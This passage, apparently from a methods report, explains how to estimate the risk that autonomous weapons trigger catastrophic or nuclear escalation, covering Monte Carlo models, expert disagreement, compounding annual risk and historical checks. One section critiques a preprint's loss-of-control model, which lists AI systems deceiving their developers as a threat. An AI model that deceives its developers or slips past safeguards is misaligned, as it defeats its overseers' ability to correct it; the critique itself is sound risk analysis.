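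Barrett and colleagues give many of their input ranges in a supplement to the paper. The main ones, together with those from the paper itself, are:

| Input | Assumed distribution |
|---|---|
| Crises per year | Between 0 and 0.06, most likely 0.02 |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days, all equally likely |
| Threat assessment conferences per year | 0 (probability 4/7) or 2 (probability 3/7) |
| Average time to resolve a display conference | 1 to 6 minutes, most likely 3.5 |
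| Russia's time to decide in a crisis, land-based missiles | 9 to 23 minutes, most likely 16 |
| Russia's time to decide in a crisis, submarine missiles | 0 to 1 minute, most likely almost 0 |
| Chance that leaders launch after a top-level false alarm in a crisis | 0 to 100%, all equally likely |
| The same chance in a calm period | 0 to 100%, weighted towards low values, average 33% |

The last two rows use the zero-failure formula from the previous section. Barrett and colleagues knew of no top-level false alarm during a crisis, so they kept the uniform prior, which averages 50%. For calm periods they had one case, the Norwegian rocket of 1995. Russia did not launch, and that one safe outcome lowers the average to 1/(1 + 2), or 33%. Many readers will find both averages far too high, and Barrett and colleagues say that uniform distributions probably overstate some of their probabilities.

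They use the same formula for the chance that a serious alarm reaches the leaders, which means assuming that none ever has. Yet they also describe the Norwegian rocket incident as roughly equivalent to a missile attack conference. If the incident counts as an alarm that reached the leaders, the average for that input becomes 2/(n + 2) instead of 1/(n + 2), where n is the number of serious alarms so far. Classifying this one event differently would therefore double the input.

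### What 10,000 runs produced

Barrett and colleagues ran the model 10,000 times using Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each input's distribution into equally probable slices and draws from every slice, so that chance doesn't leave part of a range unsampled. They did this twice, once allowing mistaken launches at any time and once ruling them out in calm periods.

| Annual probability of a mistaken launch | Possible at any time | Possible only in a crisis |
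|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 90% range | 0.02–7% | 0.001–5% |

The mean is higher than the median because the results have a long upper tail. No run can produce a probability below zero, but one with several high inputs can produce a probability many times the typical one. For example, if nine runs give 0.5% and the tenth gives 15.5%, the median is 0.5% and the mean is 2%.

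Someone who accepts the input distributions should use the mean as the probability for next year. If there is a nine in ten chance that the risk is 0.5% and a one in ten chance that it is 15.5%, the overall risk is 2%. The median is only the result of the middle run. But the mean depends heavily on the upper tail, which the generous assumptions about leaders' willingness to launch help to produce here. If a forecast gives one figure without labeling it as the mean or the median, readers can misjudge the risk by a factor of two or three.

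Ruling out launches in calm periods changes the model's structure by removing a branch of the tree. This halves the mean and cuts the median to a third of its previous value. The bottom of the 90% range falls twentyfold, while the top barely changes. The effect on the mean and median is modest compared with the spread within each version, where the top of the range is 350 times the bottom with the branch and 5,000 times without it. In the wiki's chain, structure mattered more than the assumed ranges, so an analyst has to test which kind of uncertainty is larger in each model.

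### Which inputs mattered most

Barrett and colleagues used rank correlation to find the most influential inputs. The analyst ranks all the runs by the value of one input, ranks them again by the result, and measures how closely the two rankings agree. A correlation of 1 means a higher input always came with a higher result, and 0 means no consistent relationship.

The most important inputs were the time leaders had to decide, the number of threat assessment conferences a year, the chance that an apparent attack came from land-based missiles rather than submarines, and the chance that leaders launch. Their ranking depended on the level of tension and on whether launches were possible in calm periods. The probability of nuclear terrorism mattered little despite its very wide range, because terrorism produced top-level alarms far less often than ordinary false alarms did.

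Rank correlation measures the effect of the uncertainty the analyst assigned to each input. An input fixed at a single value scores zero, however much the result depends on it. The method can also miss an input that raises the result up to a point and then lowers it. The number of drones could have this effect if a few drones make clashes more common but a large fleet deters them.

A separate experiment with the model supports the finding about time. Barrett and colleagues assumed that both countries keep their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, which gives leaders more time to decide. With the same number of false alarms, the median annual probability fell from 0.9% to 0.3%, or from 0.3% to 0.03% when only crises could lead to a launch.

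Reducing the number of false alarms had less effect than one might expect. In a simplified version of the calm branch, if there were n serious alarms in 37 years and none reached the leaders, the expected number that reach them each year is n/37 × 1/(n + 2). This is 0.026 with two alarms a year and still 0.026 with one, because a record of fewer alarms leaves more doubt about whether the next one will be stopped before it reaches the leaders. The number of confrontations nearly cancelled out in the same way in the previous section. This result may be a reasonable statement of ignorance, but it would mislead a government that wanted to know whether better sensors reduce the danger.

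### Checks on the model and paths it leaves out

Barrett and colleagues ran their own statistical check against the historical record. They assumed that the warning systems and procedures had been in place for 37 years without a mistaken launch. If the annual probability of such a launch were p, the chance of 37 years without one would be (1 − p)^37. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 8%, so the record would give grounds for rejecting a model with a mean above 8%. Their means of 1% and 2% are below this limit. They concede that many readers will think the limit too lenient, since it would also allow estimates several times their own.

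They also compared their median of 0.9% a year with Hellman's estimate of about 1%. The close agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Hellman's figure covers nuclear war from every cause, while theirs covers only mistaken launches after false alarms. They also took their range for the frequency of crises from his work, so the two estimates are not fully independent.

The model's generous priors push its estimate up, while omitting some causes pushes it down. *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, a later paper by Barrett for the RAND Corporation, presents three fault trees, and only the first resembles the 2013 model. The second begins with a conventional war near Russia, in which American forces cross a threshold that leads Russia to use a tactical nuclear weapon and then strategic ones. The third begins with a false signal in "Dead Hand", a Russian system that allows a nuclear launch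 without orders from national leaders at the time.

The second tree is the most relevant to autonomous weapons. It distinguishes thresholds crossed because leaders misjudged the opponent from those crossed because part of their own forces made a mistake, such as bombing the wrong target. A drone attack on a Russian command post without approval would be a mistake by part of a country's own forces. The 2013 model has no path for such an attack, so none of its 10,000 runs could include one. The model's 90% range therefore describes uncertainty about only one route to nuclear war.

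### Why experts differ by factors of thousands

A Monte Carlo simulation needs ranges, and analysts often get them from experts. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) tested how much experts disagree. In 2024, the think tank held three workshops on US conflicts with North Korea, Russia and China. The 36 participants included nuclear specialists, country specialists and forecasters with strong records. Each workshop considered four invented crises set in 2029, each beginning with 25 deaths.

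Participants estimated the chance of moving between six thresholds: the initial crisis, 100 further deaths, an alert of the adversary's nuclear forces, the adversary's use of a nuclear weapon in the region, American nuclear use, and a nuclear attack by the adversary on a US state. They had to give a probability for each step to the next threshold and could add probabilities for jumps, such as straight from the initial crisis to a nuclear attack on a US state. "Use" covered any nuclear explosion outside the country's own territory, including a test in a remote place.

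The Carnegie Endowment measured disagreement by dividing the 85th percentile of the estimates by the 15th, so that a few extreme answers would not dominate. Participants disagreed by many orders of magnitude about the chance of nuclear use, and especially about the chance of a nuclear attack on a US state. For one of the crises with China, estimates of the chance of such an attack ranged over twenty orders of magnitude, including the extremes.

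Disagreements that look reasonable at each step become so large because the probabilities are multiplied. If one expert gives every step a 10% chance and another gives every step 1%, their estimates differ by a factor of 10 after one step. After three steps, which lead to nuclear use if the crisis passes every threshold in order, they differ by a factor of 1,000. After all five, the first expert's probability is one in 100,000 and the second's is one in 10 billion, a factor of 100,000. For estimates to differ by twenty orders of magnitude after five steps, a disagreement of the same size at each step would have to be a factor of 10,000.

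This calculation assumes that each expert is consistently optimistic or pessimistic across the steps. If experts were optimistic about some steps and pessimistic about others at random, many of the differences would cancel. On a logarithmic scale, the combined spread from independent differences grows with the square root of the number of steps, so a tenfold spread at each of five steps would produce a combined spread of about 170-fold, not 100,000-fold. Very large spreads suggest that the same people give low estimates throughout, or that a few steps have extremely low estimates.

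The order of averaging and multiplying therefore matters when an analyst combines experts. If the analyst averages the two experts' answers at each step, which gives 5.5%, and then multiplies the averages, the result for five steps is about one in two million. Multiplying out each expert's chain first and then averaging the two results gives one in 200,000, ten times as much. The second method is right if one of the experts is right about every step and the analyst does not know which, because it keeps each expert's answers together.

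Each ratio pools different people's answers about four different crises, so part of the spread may reflect real differences between the crises. Each workshop also had its own participants and scenarios, which the Carnegie Endowment regrets because it prevents a direct comparison of the countries. A wider spread at one workshop therefore doesn't prove that its country is harder to predict. Differences among extremely small answers may also mean little, since someone who writes one in 10 billion and someone who writes one in a quadrillion both mean that the event will not happen. But 10% and 1% for a single step are different forecasts, and the gap between them grows with every further step.

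### Disagreement about the path itself

The workshops also revealed structural uncertainty about how a crisis would escalate. Because a crisis can skip some of the six thresholds, there are sixteen routes from the initial crisis to a nuclear attack on a US state. On average, participants' estimates implied a 70–75% chance that such an attack, if it happened, would come by their own most likely route. But for each crisis, participants as a group favoured between five and eight different routes. In one North Korean crisis, one participant's estimates implied that any attack on a US state would almost certainly come by a direct jump, while another's implied that it would certainly come after the crisis had passed every threshold in order.

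Each participant would have thought that a simulation built from the other's answers had the wrong structure. This is more surprising because most participants stressed in discussion how hard it was to foresee the course of a crisis. The Carnegie Endowment does not claim to know whether their remarks or their estimates were more reliable. It also notes that the estimates may be biased, because participants had to estimate the steps in order but could leave out the jumps.

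They also disagreed about whether the way a crisis starts still matters after the first nuclear explosion. In 18 of 39 sets of answers, the pattern of beliefs about controlling further escalation stayed the same for all four crises, and in the other 21 it changed. If the start no longer matters, the analyst can take the probabilities for the last steps of a chain that begins with an autonomous weapon from work on any nuclear crisis. Otherwise, a war that began with a machine's mistake needs its own estimates, perhaps lower ones, because both governments might find it easier to stop.

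The Carnegie Endowment also calculated how much a 1% reduction in each probability would reduce the chance of an attack on a US state. In a single chain, reducing any step's probability by 1% reduces the chance of an attack by 1%. When there are several routes, a step that most of them share matters more than one that a crisis can bypass. Steps near the top of the escalation ladder usually had the largest effect, but participants struggled to suggest ways to make them less likely. Preventing an early nuclear alert looked more practical. Participants' answers implied a 40–45% chance that an adversary's nuclear alert, if one occurred, would come before the crisis had caused 100 further deaths.

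### How a simulation can look too certain

A preprint posted in June 2026 gives a far narrower range for an equally uncertain event. It puts the chance that people lose control of advanced AI by 2070 at 12.8%, with a 90% interval of 11.3–14.4%. Its model covers six threats, such as AI systems that deceive their developers. The model multiplies the probability of each threat by the chance that two or three safeguards fail, then adds the six products.

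The arithmetic is sound. The central inputs give 12.4%, and independent sampling of the printed ranges gives a 90% interval of roughly 11–15%. The assumptions make this interval narrow. The calculation treats all 23 inputs as independent, so high values on one path cancel low values on another. The range for every safeguard against loss of control extends exactly ten percentage points either side of its central value, and according to the notes, several of these ranges have no direct source.

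The safeguards also overlap. Techniques for making AI systems follow their developers' intentions protect against three of the six threats, and if they work worse than expected against one, they will probably work worse against the other two. The model gives 4.3% with every input at its low end and 30% with every input at its high end. The same problem appears in the preprint's own sensitivity test, where changing only the probabilities of the six threats, all in the same direction, gives 8.2% or 17.9%, both well outside the published 90% interval.

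The narrow interval shows only how much the result varies if the ranges, the independence assumption and the list of threats are all correct, though the preprint treats it as a sign of robustness. A crisis model with many inputs can mislead in the same way. Splitting one uncertain step into five and sampling the parts independently narrows the interval, even though nobody has learned anything new about the step.

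### Choosing ranges, linking inputs and comparing structures

A range should have a stated source and meaning, such as a 90% chance of containing the true value. If the source is a count, the range should reflect the number of cases. For example, after six confrontations without nuclear use, the uniform prior gives an average escalation probability of 12.5%, with a 90% range of 0.7–35%. Entering 10–15% because it looks like a reasonable margin around the average would hide nearly all of the uncertainty.

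The shape of the distribution matters when the range is wide. Suppose the last step of a chain has a probability somewhere between 0.01% and 10%. If every value is equally likely, the average is 5%, because nine-tenths of the range lies above 1%. If every doubling is equally likely, so that the probability is as likely to fall between 0.1% and 0.2% as between 1% and 2%, the average is about 1.4% and the median 0.3%. The second distribution usually fits better when an analyst doesn't know whether a probability is nearer to one in ten or one in a thousand. An analyst who is unsure which fits should run both and report the difference.

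To decide which inputs to link, the analyst can ask what news would change several of them at once. Learning that a rival has put its forces on alert would raise the chances of both misinterpretation and retaliation, so those inputs should rise together. The clearest way to link them is to draw the level of tension first and then draw the other inputs from ranges suited to that level, as with the common software flaw earlier. If nothing is known about the links, one run with independent inputs and another with all of them moving together give useful limits. When the inputs come from experts, each run can use one expert's complete set of answers.

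Alternative structures need separate models. For a clash between armed drones, one model might use a single escalation probability for every incident. Another could separate crises from calm periods, and a third could add a route in which the drone's owner deliberately chooses a larger war. The analyst should first check that the chain of events in each model reaches the stated catastrophe, since running a model more times will not add a missing last step. Someone who didn't build the models is more likely to notice an omission, so it helps to ask such a person to describe how the catastrophe could happen, then check whether the models include that route.

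Analysts should show the results from different model structures side by side before averaging them. If one structure gives 0.2% a year and another gives 3%, equal weights produce an average of 1.6%, which neither structure gives. Giving the second structure only a 10% chance of being right still raises the average from 0.2% to 0.48%, so a structure the analyst considers unlikely can contribute more than half of the estimated risk.

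The analyst should then repeat the sensitivity test for each model structure, because the most important input may change. It could be the yearly number of incidents if the model uses one escalation probability for all incidents, or the number of crises if the model treats only crises as dangerous. In the second case, better counts of ordinary drone encounters would hardly improve the estimate.

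## Going from one year to ten

The formula for several incidents in a year also works for several years in a decade. If every year has the same chance p of catastrophe and the years are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years is

P₁₀ = 1 − (1 − p)^10.

An annual probability of 1% compounds to 9.6% over ten years, and 5% compounds to 40.1%, so the Longterm Wiki's ten-year range of 10–40% is its annual range of 1–5%, compounded and rounded. The arithmetic is correct, but it requires a known annual probability that stays the same for ten years, and neither condition holds for autonomous weapons.

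### Compounding, and working back from a decade

Multiplying the annual probability by ten overstates the risk, slightly when the probability is small and badly when it is large.

| Annual probability | Multiplied by ten | Compounded over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 10% | 9.6% |
| 5% | 50% | 40.1% |
| 10% | 100% | 65.1% |
| 15% | 150% | 80.3% |

The middle column is the expected number of years with a catastrophe. A decade with two such years counts twice toward that number but only once toward the chance of at least one, so the gap between the two columns widens.

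To get from a decade back to a year, the analyst reverses the formula:

p = 1 − (1 − P₁₀)^(1/10).

A ten-year probability of 40% corresponds to 5.0% a year. Dividing 40% by ten gives 4% a year, which compounds to only 33.5% over ten years. In *Time to Nuclear Armageddon*, Graves (2019) uses the same method to convert a report's estimate of the risk of nuclear war, around 10% over a century, to 0.105% a year. He notes that this ignores the report's remark that the likelihood had probably decreased.

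The reverse formula gives no finite annual rate when the ten-year probability is 100%. Barrett and colleagues met this problem when they estimated yearly rates of nuclear terrorism from a survey in which Senator Richard Lugar had asked security experts for the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. Some experts answered 100%. Barrett and colleagues replaced those answers with 99%, which is equivalent to 0.46 attacks a year. If they had chosen 99.9%, the rate would have been 0.69. The choice hardly affected their results, because terrorism contributed little to the total, but an arbitrary cap could greatly affect the results of another model.

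Converting between annual and multi-year probabilities is also a quick way to check a published forecast. Graves estimates an 11% chance of nuclear war in 40 years, which corresponds to 0.29% a year. But he assumes one grave crisis every 57 years on average, and his distribution for the chance that such a crisis leads to war has a mean of 44%. Together these assumptions give about 0.78% a year, or 27% over 40 years. The software behind his estimate may contain a further assumption, but he does not state one in the paper.

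### When the rate is constant but unknown

Suppose a forecaster thinks the annual probability is either 0.1% or 10%, with equal chances, and will stay the same for the whole decade. The danger might depend, for example, on whether rival fleets have a flaw that makes their drones provoke each other. If the annual probability is 0.1%, the ten-year probability is 1.0%, and if it is 10%, the ten-year probability is 65.1%. The forecaster doesn't know which case applies, so the overall ten-year probability is the average of the two, 33.1%. Compounding the mean annual probability of 5.05% instead gives 40.4%, which is too high.

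The same unknown annual probability applies to all ten years, so the uncertainty about it doesn't average out the way luck does over many rolls of a die. Either the probability is low in all ten years or it is high in all ten. If it is high, part of the extra danger falls in decades that would already have had a catastrophe, and a second catastrophe doesn't raise the chance of at least one.

Compounding the mean always errs in this direction. Write f(p) = 1 − (1 − p)^10 for the ten-year probability. Its second derivative is −90(1 − p)^8, which is negative for every p below 1, so the curve bends downwards. A straight line that touches such a curve at one point lies above it everywhere else. Let m be the mean annual probability, and draw the line that touches the curve at m. For every p,

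f(p) ≤ f(m) + f′(m)(p − m).

Now average both sides over the possible values of p. The average of p − m is zero, because m is the mean, so the last term disappears and

average of f(p) ≤ f(m).

This is Jensen's inequality for a concave function. The two sides are equal only if p is known with certainty. In the example, the line gives 9.4% at p = 0.1%, where the true value is 1.0%, and 71.5% at p = 10%, where the true value is 65.1%. The line is too high by 8.4 and 6.4 points, which average to the 7.4-point error.

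The size of the error depends mostly on how widely the possible values of p are spread. It is approximately 45(1 − m)^8 times the variance of p, so halving the standard deviation cuts the error to about a quarter.

| Belief about the constant annual probability | Mean | Compounding the mean | Averaging the ten-year probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere from 1% to 5%, all values equally likely | 3% | 26.3% | 25.8% |
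| One third of 1%, 1% or 3%, equally likely | 1.4% | 13.5% | 13.0% |
| Midpoints of the wiki's four deployment scenarios | About 3.5% | 30% | 27% |
| 0.1% or 10%, equally likely | 5.05% | 40.4% | 33.1% |

The first row uses the wiki's overall range. The second uses Hellman's range for the risk of a major nuclear war as it stood before Russia invaded Ukraine, which he put "on the order of" 1% a year. For both, the error is about half a percentage point, far smaller than any other uncertainty in the estimate. The error reaches three points for the wiki's deployment scenarios, which differ in how widely armed forces use the weapons. An analyst can therefore compound the mean if the candidate values lie within a few percentage points of each other, but not if some are a hundred times as large as others.

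The error also grows with the length of the forecast. Marginal Revolution's *What is the Probability of a Nuclear War?* (2019) takes an annual probability of 1.17% from Luisa Rodriguez's survey of expert predictions and models, and calculates that a child with a life expectancy of 75 years has a nearly 60% chance of living through a nuclear war. Suppose that 1.17% were the mean of two equally likely values, 0.2% and 2.14%. The correct ten-year probability would then be 10.7% instead of 11.1%, a trivial difference, but the correct 75-year probability would be 47% instead of 59%. Marginal Revolution's *Cumulative probabilities for nuclear war* (2022) shares cumulative figures from the economist Max Roser, but cautions against treating them as exact about the independence of events.

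### When the rate changes at random

Compounding the mean is correct if the annual probability varies randomly and independently from year to year. Suppose a coin toss each January determines whether that year has a 0.1% or a 10% chance of catastrophe. Each year then passes safely with probability 94.95%, the average of 99.9% and 90%. Because the tosses are independent, the probability of ten safe years is 0.9495^10, and the ten-year probability of catastrophe is 40.4%.

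The ten-year risk involves both kinds of uncertainty. Nobody can predict which years will bring a crisis between two rivals, and a crisis this year may have little to do with one in 2033, so that part of the risk resembles the yearly coin toss. Other unknowns, such as whether officers can recall a drone in time or whether losing one provokes less retaliation than losing a crewed aircraft, stay the same every year until somebody changes the drones or the rules.

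Many causes, such as a government's term of office or a generation of software, last several years but less than a decade. If the toss took place every five years, the chance of a safe five-year period would be the average of 99.5% and 59.0%, or 79.3%. The chance of two safe periods in a row would be 62.8%.

| How long each value lasts | Ten-year probability |
|---|---|
| One year | 40.4% |
| Five years | 37.2% |
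| Ten years | 33.1% |

The mean annual probability is 5.05% in every row. The rows differ only in the dependence between years, and stronger dependence lowers the ten-year probability by about a fifth. Dependence also matters for the wiki's four scenarios. Their ten-year probability is 27% if the world stays in one scenario for the whole decade, but closer to 30% if armed forces move between the scenarios at random.

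### What quiet years teach a forecaster

A forecaster who is unsure of a constant rate should change the forecast as years pass without a catastrophe. Take the one who gave equal odds to 0.1% and 10%. Five quiet years were likely in the first case (99.5%) and less likely in the second (59.0%). By Bayes' rule, the chance that the true value is 10% falls from 50% to 0.590/(0.995 + 0.590), or 37%. The probability for the sixth year is therefore

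0.37 × 10% + 0.63 × 0.1% = 3.8%.

The forecaster's estimate of the annual probability starts at 5.05% and falls to 2.9% after nine years without a catastrophic escalation. It falls only because the forecaster has more information. The drones, the rival governments and the true rate are unchanged.

The ten-year probability is 33% rather than 40% because the annual probability falls with each quiet year. The chance of a decade without catastrophic escalation is (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − h₁₀), where h₁ is the probability for the first year, h₂ the probability for the second year after one quiet year, and so on. This product is correct whether or not the years are independent. Here h falls from 5.05% to 2.9%, and the product is 66.9%. Compounding 5.05% ten times gives 40% because it assumes that the forecaster will learn nothing from nine quiet years.

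*A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that extending published estimates of nuclear risk at a constant annual rate overstates the long-term risk. At a constant 5% a year, the chance of nuclear war within a century is 99.4%. If the estimate starts at 5% but is lowered after each year without war, the chance is 83%. With inputs that the post considers more realistic, the chance is 76% at a constant rate and 57% when the estimate is updated each year.

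A version of the learning model is simple enough to work out by hand. Let the forecaster start with an imaginary record of twenty years, one with a catastrophe and nineteen without. The first year's probability is 1/20, or 5%. After one quiet year it is 1/21, after two it is 1/22, and the chance of ten quiet years in a row is

19/20 × 20/21 × … × 28/29 = 19/29.

All the numbers in between cancel, so the ten-year probability is 10/29, or 34%, compared with 40% at a constant 5% a year. Over a century, the chance of no catastrophe is 19/119, or 16%, close to the post's result.

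How fast the forecast should fall depends on how much the forecaster knew at the start. At one extreme, a rule named after the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott predicts how long something will last from its age alone. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, a critique of the rule, shows that it implies a yearly rate of ending of 1/T for something that has lasted T years. If autonomous weapons have been in routine use for five years without a catastrophe, the rule gives a 5/15 chance of ten more years without one, and so a 67% chance of catastrophe, simply because the record is short. The critique objects that most things have characteristic time scales, which a forecaster can and should build into the starting assumptions. For autonomous weapons, one such time scale is the interval between serious crises, and records from before the weapons existed can help to estimate it.

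### Mistaking learning for safety

Engineers found the same effect in equipment records. Proschan (2000), in *Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate*, examined air-conditioning failures in a fleet of jets. The pooled records seemed to show that the systems became more reliable with time, but each aircraft's failure rate was constant. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026*, a study of computer hard drives, explains that this pattern arises because weaker units fail first, leaving a growing share of reliable ones. Demographers find the same effect in human deaths, as *An Exact Poisson Mixture Representation of Siler Remaining Life Expectancy* (2026) describes.

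An engineer can settle the matter by sorting the records by aircraft or by drive model, but a forecaster of catastrophic war can't, because there is only one world and no autonomous-weapon crisis has yet led to such a war. A government that sees the estimate fall from 5% to 3.8% may credit its new safety rules, although the estimate would have fallen without them. Evidence that the rules work has to come from earlier steps in the crisis chain, such as fewer unapproved attacks per flight hour or more successful recalls.

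An interviewer can check whether an expert's forecast assumes a constant rate by asking when the cumulative risk will reach 20% and when it will reach 50%. The hazard rate is the chance of failure in the next interval, given none so far. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies the idea to software agents, whose chance of finishing a task falls as the task gets longer. Under a constant hazard rate, the task length at which 20% of attempts fail is about a third of the length at which half fail. The same ratio applies to the number of years before a war. At 1% a year, the cumulative risk reaches 20% after 22 years and 50% after 69. For the forecaster who was unsure between 0.1% and 10%, it reaches 20% after about five years and 50% after about 33, a ratio of about one seventh. A ratio far below one third suggests that the expert is unsure of the rate or expects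 it to fall, and that compounding the one-year answer would misrepresent the ten-year view.

### Rates that rise or fall over the decade

Suppose the danger itself grows, and the annual probability rises by one point a year, from 1% in the first year to 10% in the tenth. The chance of a decade without catastrophic escalation is then 0.99 × 0.98 × … × 0.90 = 56.5%, so the ten-year probability is 43.5%. A constant annual probability of 5.5%, the average of the ten values, gives 43.2%. The average therefore matters much more than how the probability changes from year to year. A fall from 10% to 1% also gives 43.5%, because the order of the factors doesn't affect their product.

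When the annual probabilities are small, the chance of ten years without catastrophic escalation is close to e raised to minus their sum. The ten-year probability therefore depends almost entirely on their average. Known year-to-year variation around a fixed average raises the ten-year probability slightly, whereas uncertainty about a constant annual probability lowers it.

The shape of the path still affects when a catastrophe is likely to happen. On the rising path, the chance of one in the first five years is 14%, compared with 25% at a constant 5.5%, so there is more time for a treaty or a technical fix to take effect. The worst mistake is to compound today's value over ten years. At the start of the rising path, when the annual probability is 1%, this gives 9.6%, less than a quarter of the true figure.

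A few bad years can account for most of the ten-year risk. Hellman likens the risk in each year of the war in Ukraine to a pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, which taken literally is a one-in-six chance of catastrophe. Ten ordinary years at 1% would give 9.6%, but eight ordinary years and two like those of the war would give 36%. The average over that decade is 4.1% a year, which compounds to 34%, so the average is a fair guide even when the risk is this uneven. Predicting how many bad years there will be is harder. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman estimates that the worst month of 1962 probably contained more than a tenth of all the risk in 66 years. He uses a constant rate anyway, because nobody knows when the next such month will come.

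*The Probability of Nuclear War* (Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues, 1989) models the risk of war with a starting probability and an annual reduction. In this model, if the annual probability falls by the same proportion every year, the chance that war ever happens stays below 1, whatever the starting value. If the annual probability doesn't fall, or if the proportional cuts themselves shrink at a constant rate, war eventually becomes certain.

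Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, describes the first result in terms of "years at risk". If each year's risk is a fraction b of the previous year's, the danger over all future time equals that of 1/(1 − b) years at the starting level. If the risk starts at 1% and falls by 10% a year, b is 0.9 and there are ten years at risk. The chance that a catastrophe ever happens is then 9.6%, the same as for one decade at a constant 1%. The chance of one in the first ten years is 6.3%, about two thirds of the total.

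If the cuts instead shrink, from 10% in the first year to 9% in the second, 8.1% in the third and so on, the annual probability levels off at about 0.36%, and over enough centuries a catastrophe becomes practically certain. The probability for the first decade is still only 6.9%, compared with 6.3% when the cuts stay at 10%. The condition that Avenhaus and colleagues identified is therefore decisive in the very long run but barely affects a ten-year forecast, which depends mostly on the starting level and the size of the first few cuts. Eubanks warns that any constant source of destruction, however small, eventually makes survival impossible, even if every other danger shrinks.

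A reader commenting on *A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip* distinguishes state risks, which last as long as the condition that causes them, from step risks, which come with a single transition. Two navies that patrol the same strait face a state risk. The first deployment of a new type of armed drone may carry a step risk, because operators don't yet know its faults. If that deployment carries a 5% risk and no danger remains afterwards, the ten-year probability is also 5%. Treating that 5% as an annual probability and compounding it over ten years would give about 40%.

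### Why a constant rate is doubtful for 2026–2036

Armed forces are acquiring more autonomous weapons, so there will probably be more occasions for something to go wrong even if each weapon stays as safe as it is now. The number of states also matters. Graves points out that the number of nuclear-armed states rose from five in 1970 to nine by 2019, and concludes that a model with a constant or declining risk of nuclear war is probably wrong. That rise increased the number of possible pairs of nuclear-armed states from ten to 36. Most of these pairs are not rivals, but the number of pairs will grow in the same way as more states put armed drones on contested borders.

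The technology is also changing quickly. One measure is the length of software task that AI agents can complete on their own. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* assumed in 2025 that this length doubled every seven months. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, puts the doubling time at 4.2 months for tasks on which the agents succeed 80% of the time, or about a sevenfold increase each year. These figures cover only software work, and armed forces adopt new software more slowly than companies do. Even so, the weapons of 2036 are unlikely to behave like those of 2026.

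Faster progress could raise or lower the risk, but a forecaster who doesn't know which should not assume the risk will stay constant. Suppose the annual probability starts at 1% and may either double or halve every three years. If it doubles, it reaches 8% in the tenth year and the ten-year probability is 30.1%. If it halves, the ten-year probability is 4.3%. With equal odds, the average is 17.2%, almost twice the 9.6% from a constant 1%, because the rising path adds much more risk than the falling path removes. When the annual rate is constant but its level is uncertain, compounding the mean rate overstates the ten-year probability. When the trend is uncertain, compounding the starting rate can greatly understate it, and in this example that error is much the larger of the two.

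### Converting a range

Barrett and colleagues' simulation gave a 90% range of 0.02–7% a year, which becomes 0.2–52% over a decade if the probability in each run stays constant. The range widens from 7 percentage points to 51, but this doesn't reflect any added uncertainty. A higher annual probability always gives a higher ten-year probability, so the run at the 95th percentile for one year is also at the 95th percentile for ten. In relative terms the range narrows slightly, because no probability can exceed 100%. The top is 350 times the bottom for one year and about 260 times for ten.

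The median converts in the same way, from 0.9% to 8.6%, but the mean does not. Compounding the annual mean of 2% gives 18%, which is an upper limit on the ten-year mean by Jensen's inequality. Finding the actual ten-year mean requires compounding each of the 10,000 runs separately and averaging the results.

The conversion also depends on what kind of uncertainty the annual range describes. If the probability varied independently from year to year across that range, with an average of 2%, the ten-year probability would be a single figure, 18%. The ten-year range is as wide as 0.2–52% because the same unknown annual probability applies to all ten years.

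Uncertainty about the trend in annual probability, which the one-year model doesn't need to include, widens the ten-year range. If the lowest annual probability halved every three years and the highest doubled, the ends of the range would move to about 0.09% and 95%. Each end combines an extreme starting value with an extreme trend, so the new range covers more than 90% of the possibilities.

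## Checking the estimate against the historical record

The formula that converts annual risk into ten-year risk also applies to past years. If a model gives an annual probability of catastrophe p, the chance of getting through n comparable years without one is (1 − p)^n. If that chance is tiny for the catastrophe-free years already on record, either the model's rate is too high or the world has been extremely lucky. Barrett and colleagues checked their simulation this way, and the same test works for any outcome that nobody could have missed.

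### What eighty quiet years rule out

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, about eighty years ago.

| Constant annual probability | Chance of 80 quiet years |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02% |
| 5% | 1.7% |
| 3% | 8.7% |
| 1% | 45% |
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 0.01% | 99% |

If the annual probability were 5%, the world would have had about a one-in-sixty chance of getting this far without a catastrophic escalation. At 1%, the chance would have been slightly less than one in two. Analysts often reject a rate if it gives the observed record less than a 5% chance, and by that convention they would reject any rate above 3.7% a year.

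A quiet record cannot rule out a rate for being too low, because the chance of such a record approaches 100% as the rate falls. The record also does little to distinguish between low rates. Eighty quiet years are 27 times as likely at an annual rate of 1% as at 5%, but only about twice as likely at 0.1% as at 1%, even though those last two rates differ tenfold.

The 1.7% is the probability of eighty quiet years if the annual rate is 5%, not the probability that the rate is 5%. Someone who was initially 90% sure that the rate was 5%, and assigned the other 10% to a rate of 1%, should still see a one-in-four chance that it is 5% after those eighty years.

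When a model produces a range of annual probabilities, the correct check is to calculate the chance of the historical record under each one and average the results. For example, a model might give equal odds to 0.1% and 10% a year. The chance of eighty quiet years is 92% at the lower rate and 0.02% at the higher, which averages to 46%. The model therefore passes, although the record makes the 10% rate very hard to believe. Using the mean rate of 5.05% instead would give a chance of only 1.6% and wrongly suggest that the model fails.

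A long period with few large conventional wars is weaker evidence that their underlying rate has changed than it looks. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) simulates the wars of 1823–2003 on the assumption that the rate never changed. At most five wars in the top quarter by size began between 1940 and 2003, and most of the simulated histories contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful. Historians singled out the "long peace" after seeing that it was peaceful, so a fair test measures how often such a stretch would occur anywhere in the record. The model gives a 43% chance per century of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War. That is about 0.56% a year, which implies a 64% chance of eighty years without such a war.

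### Why changing conditions weaken the test

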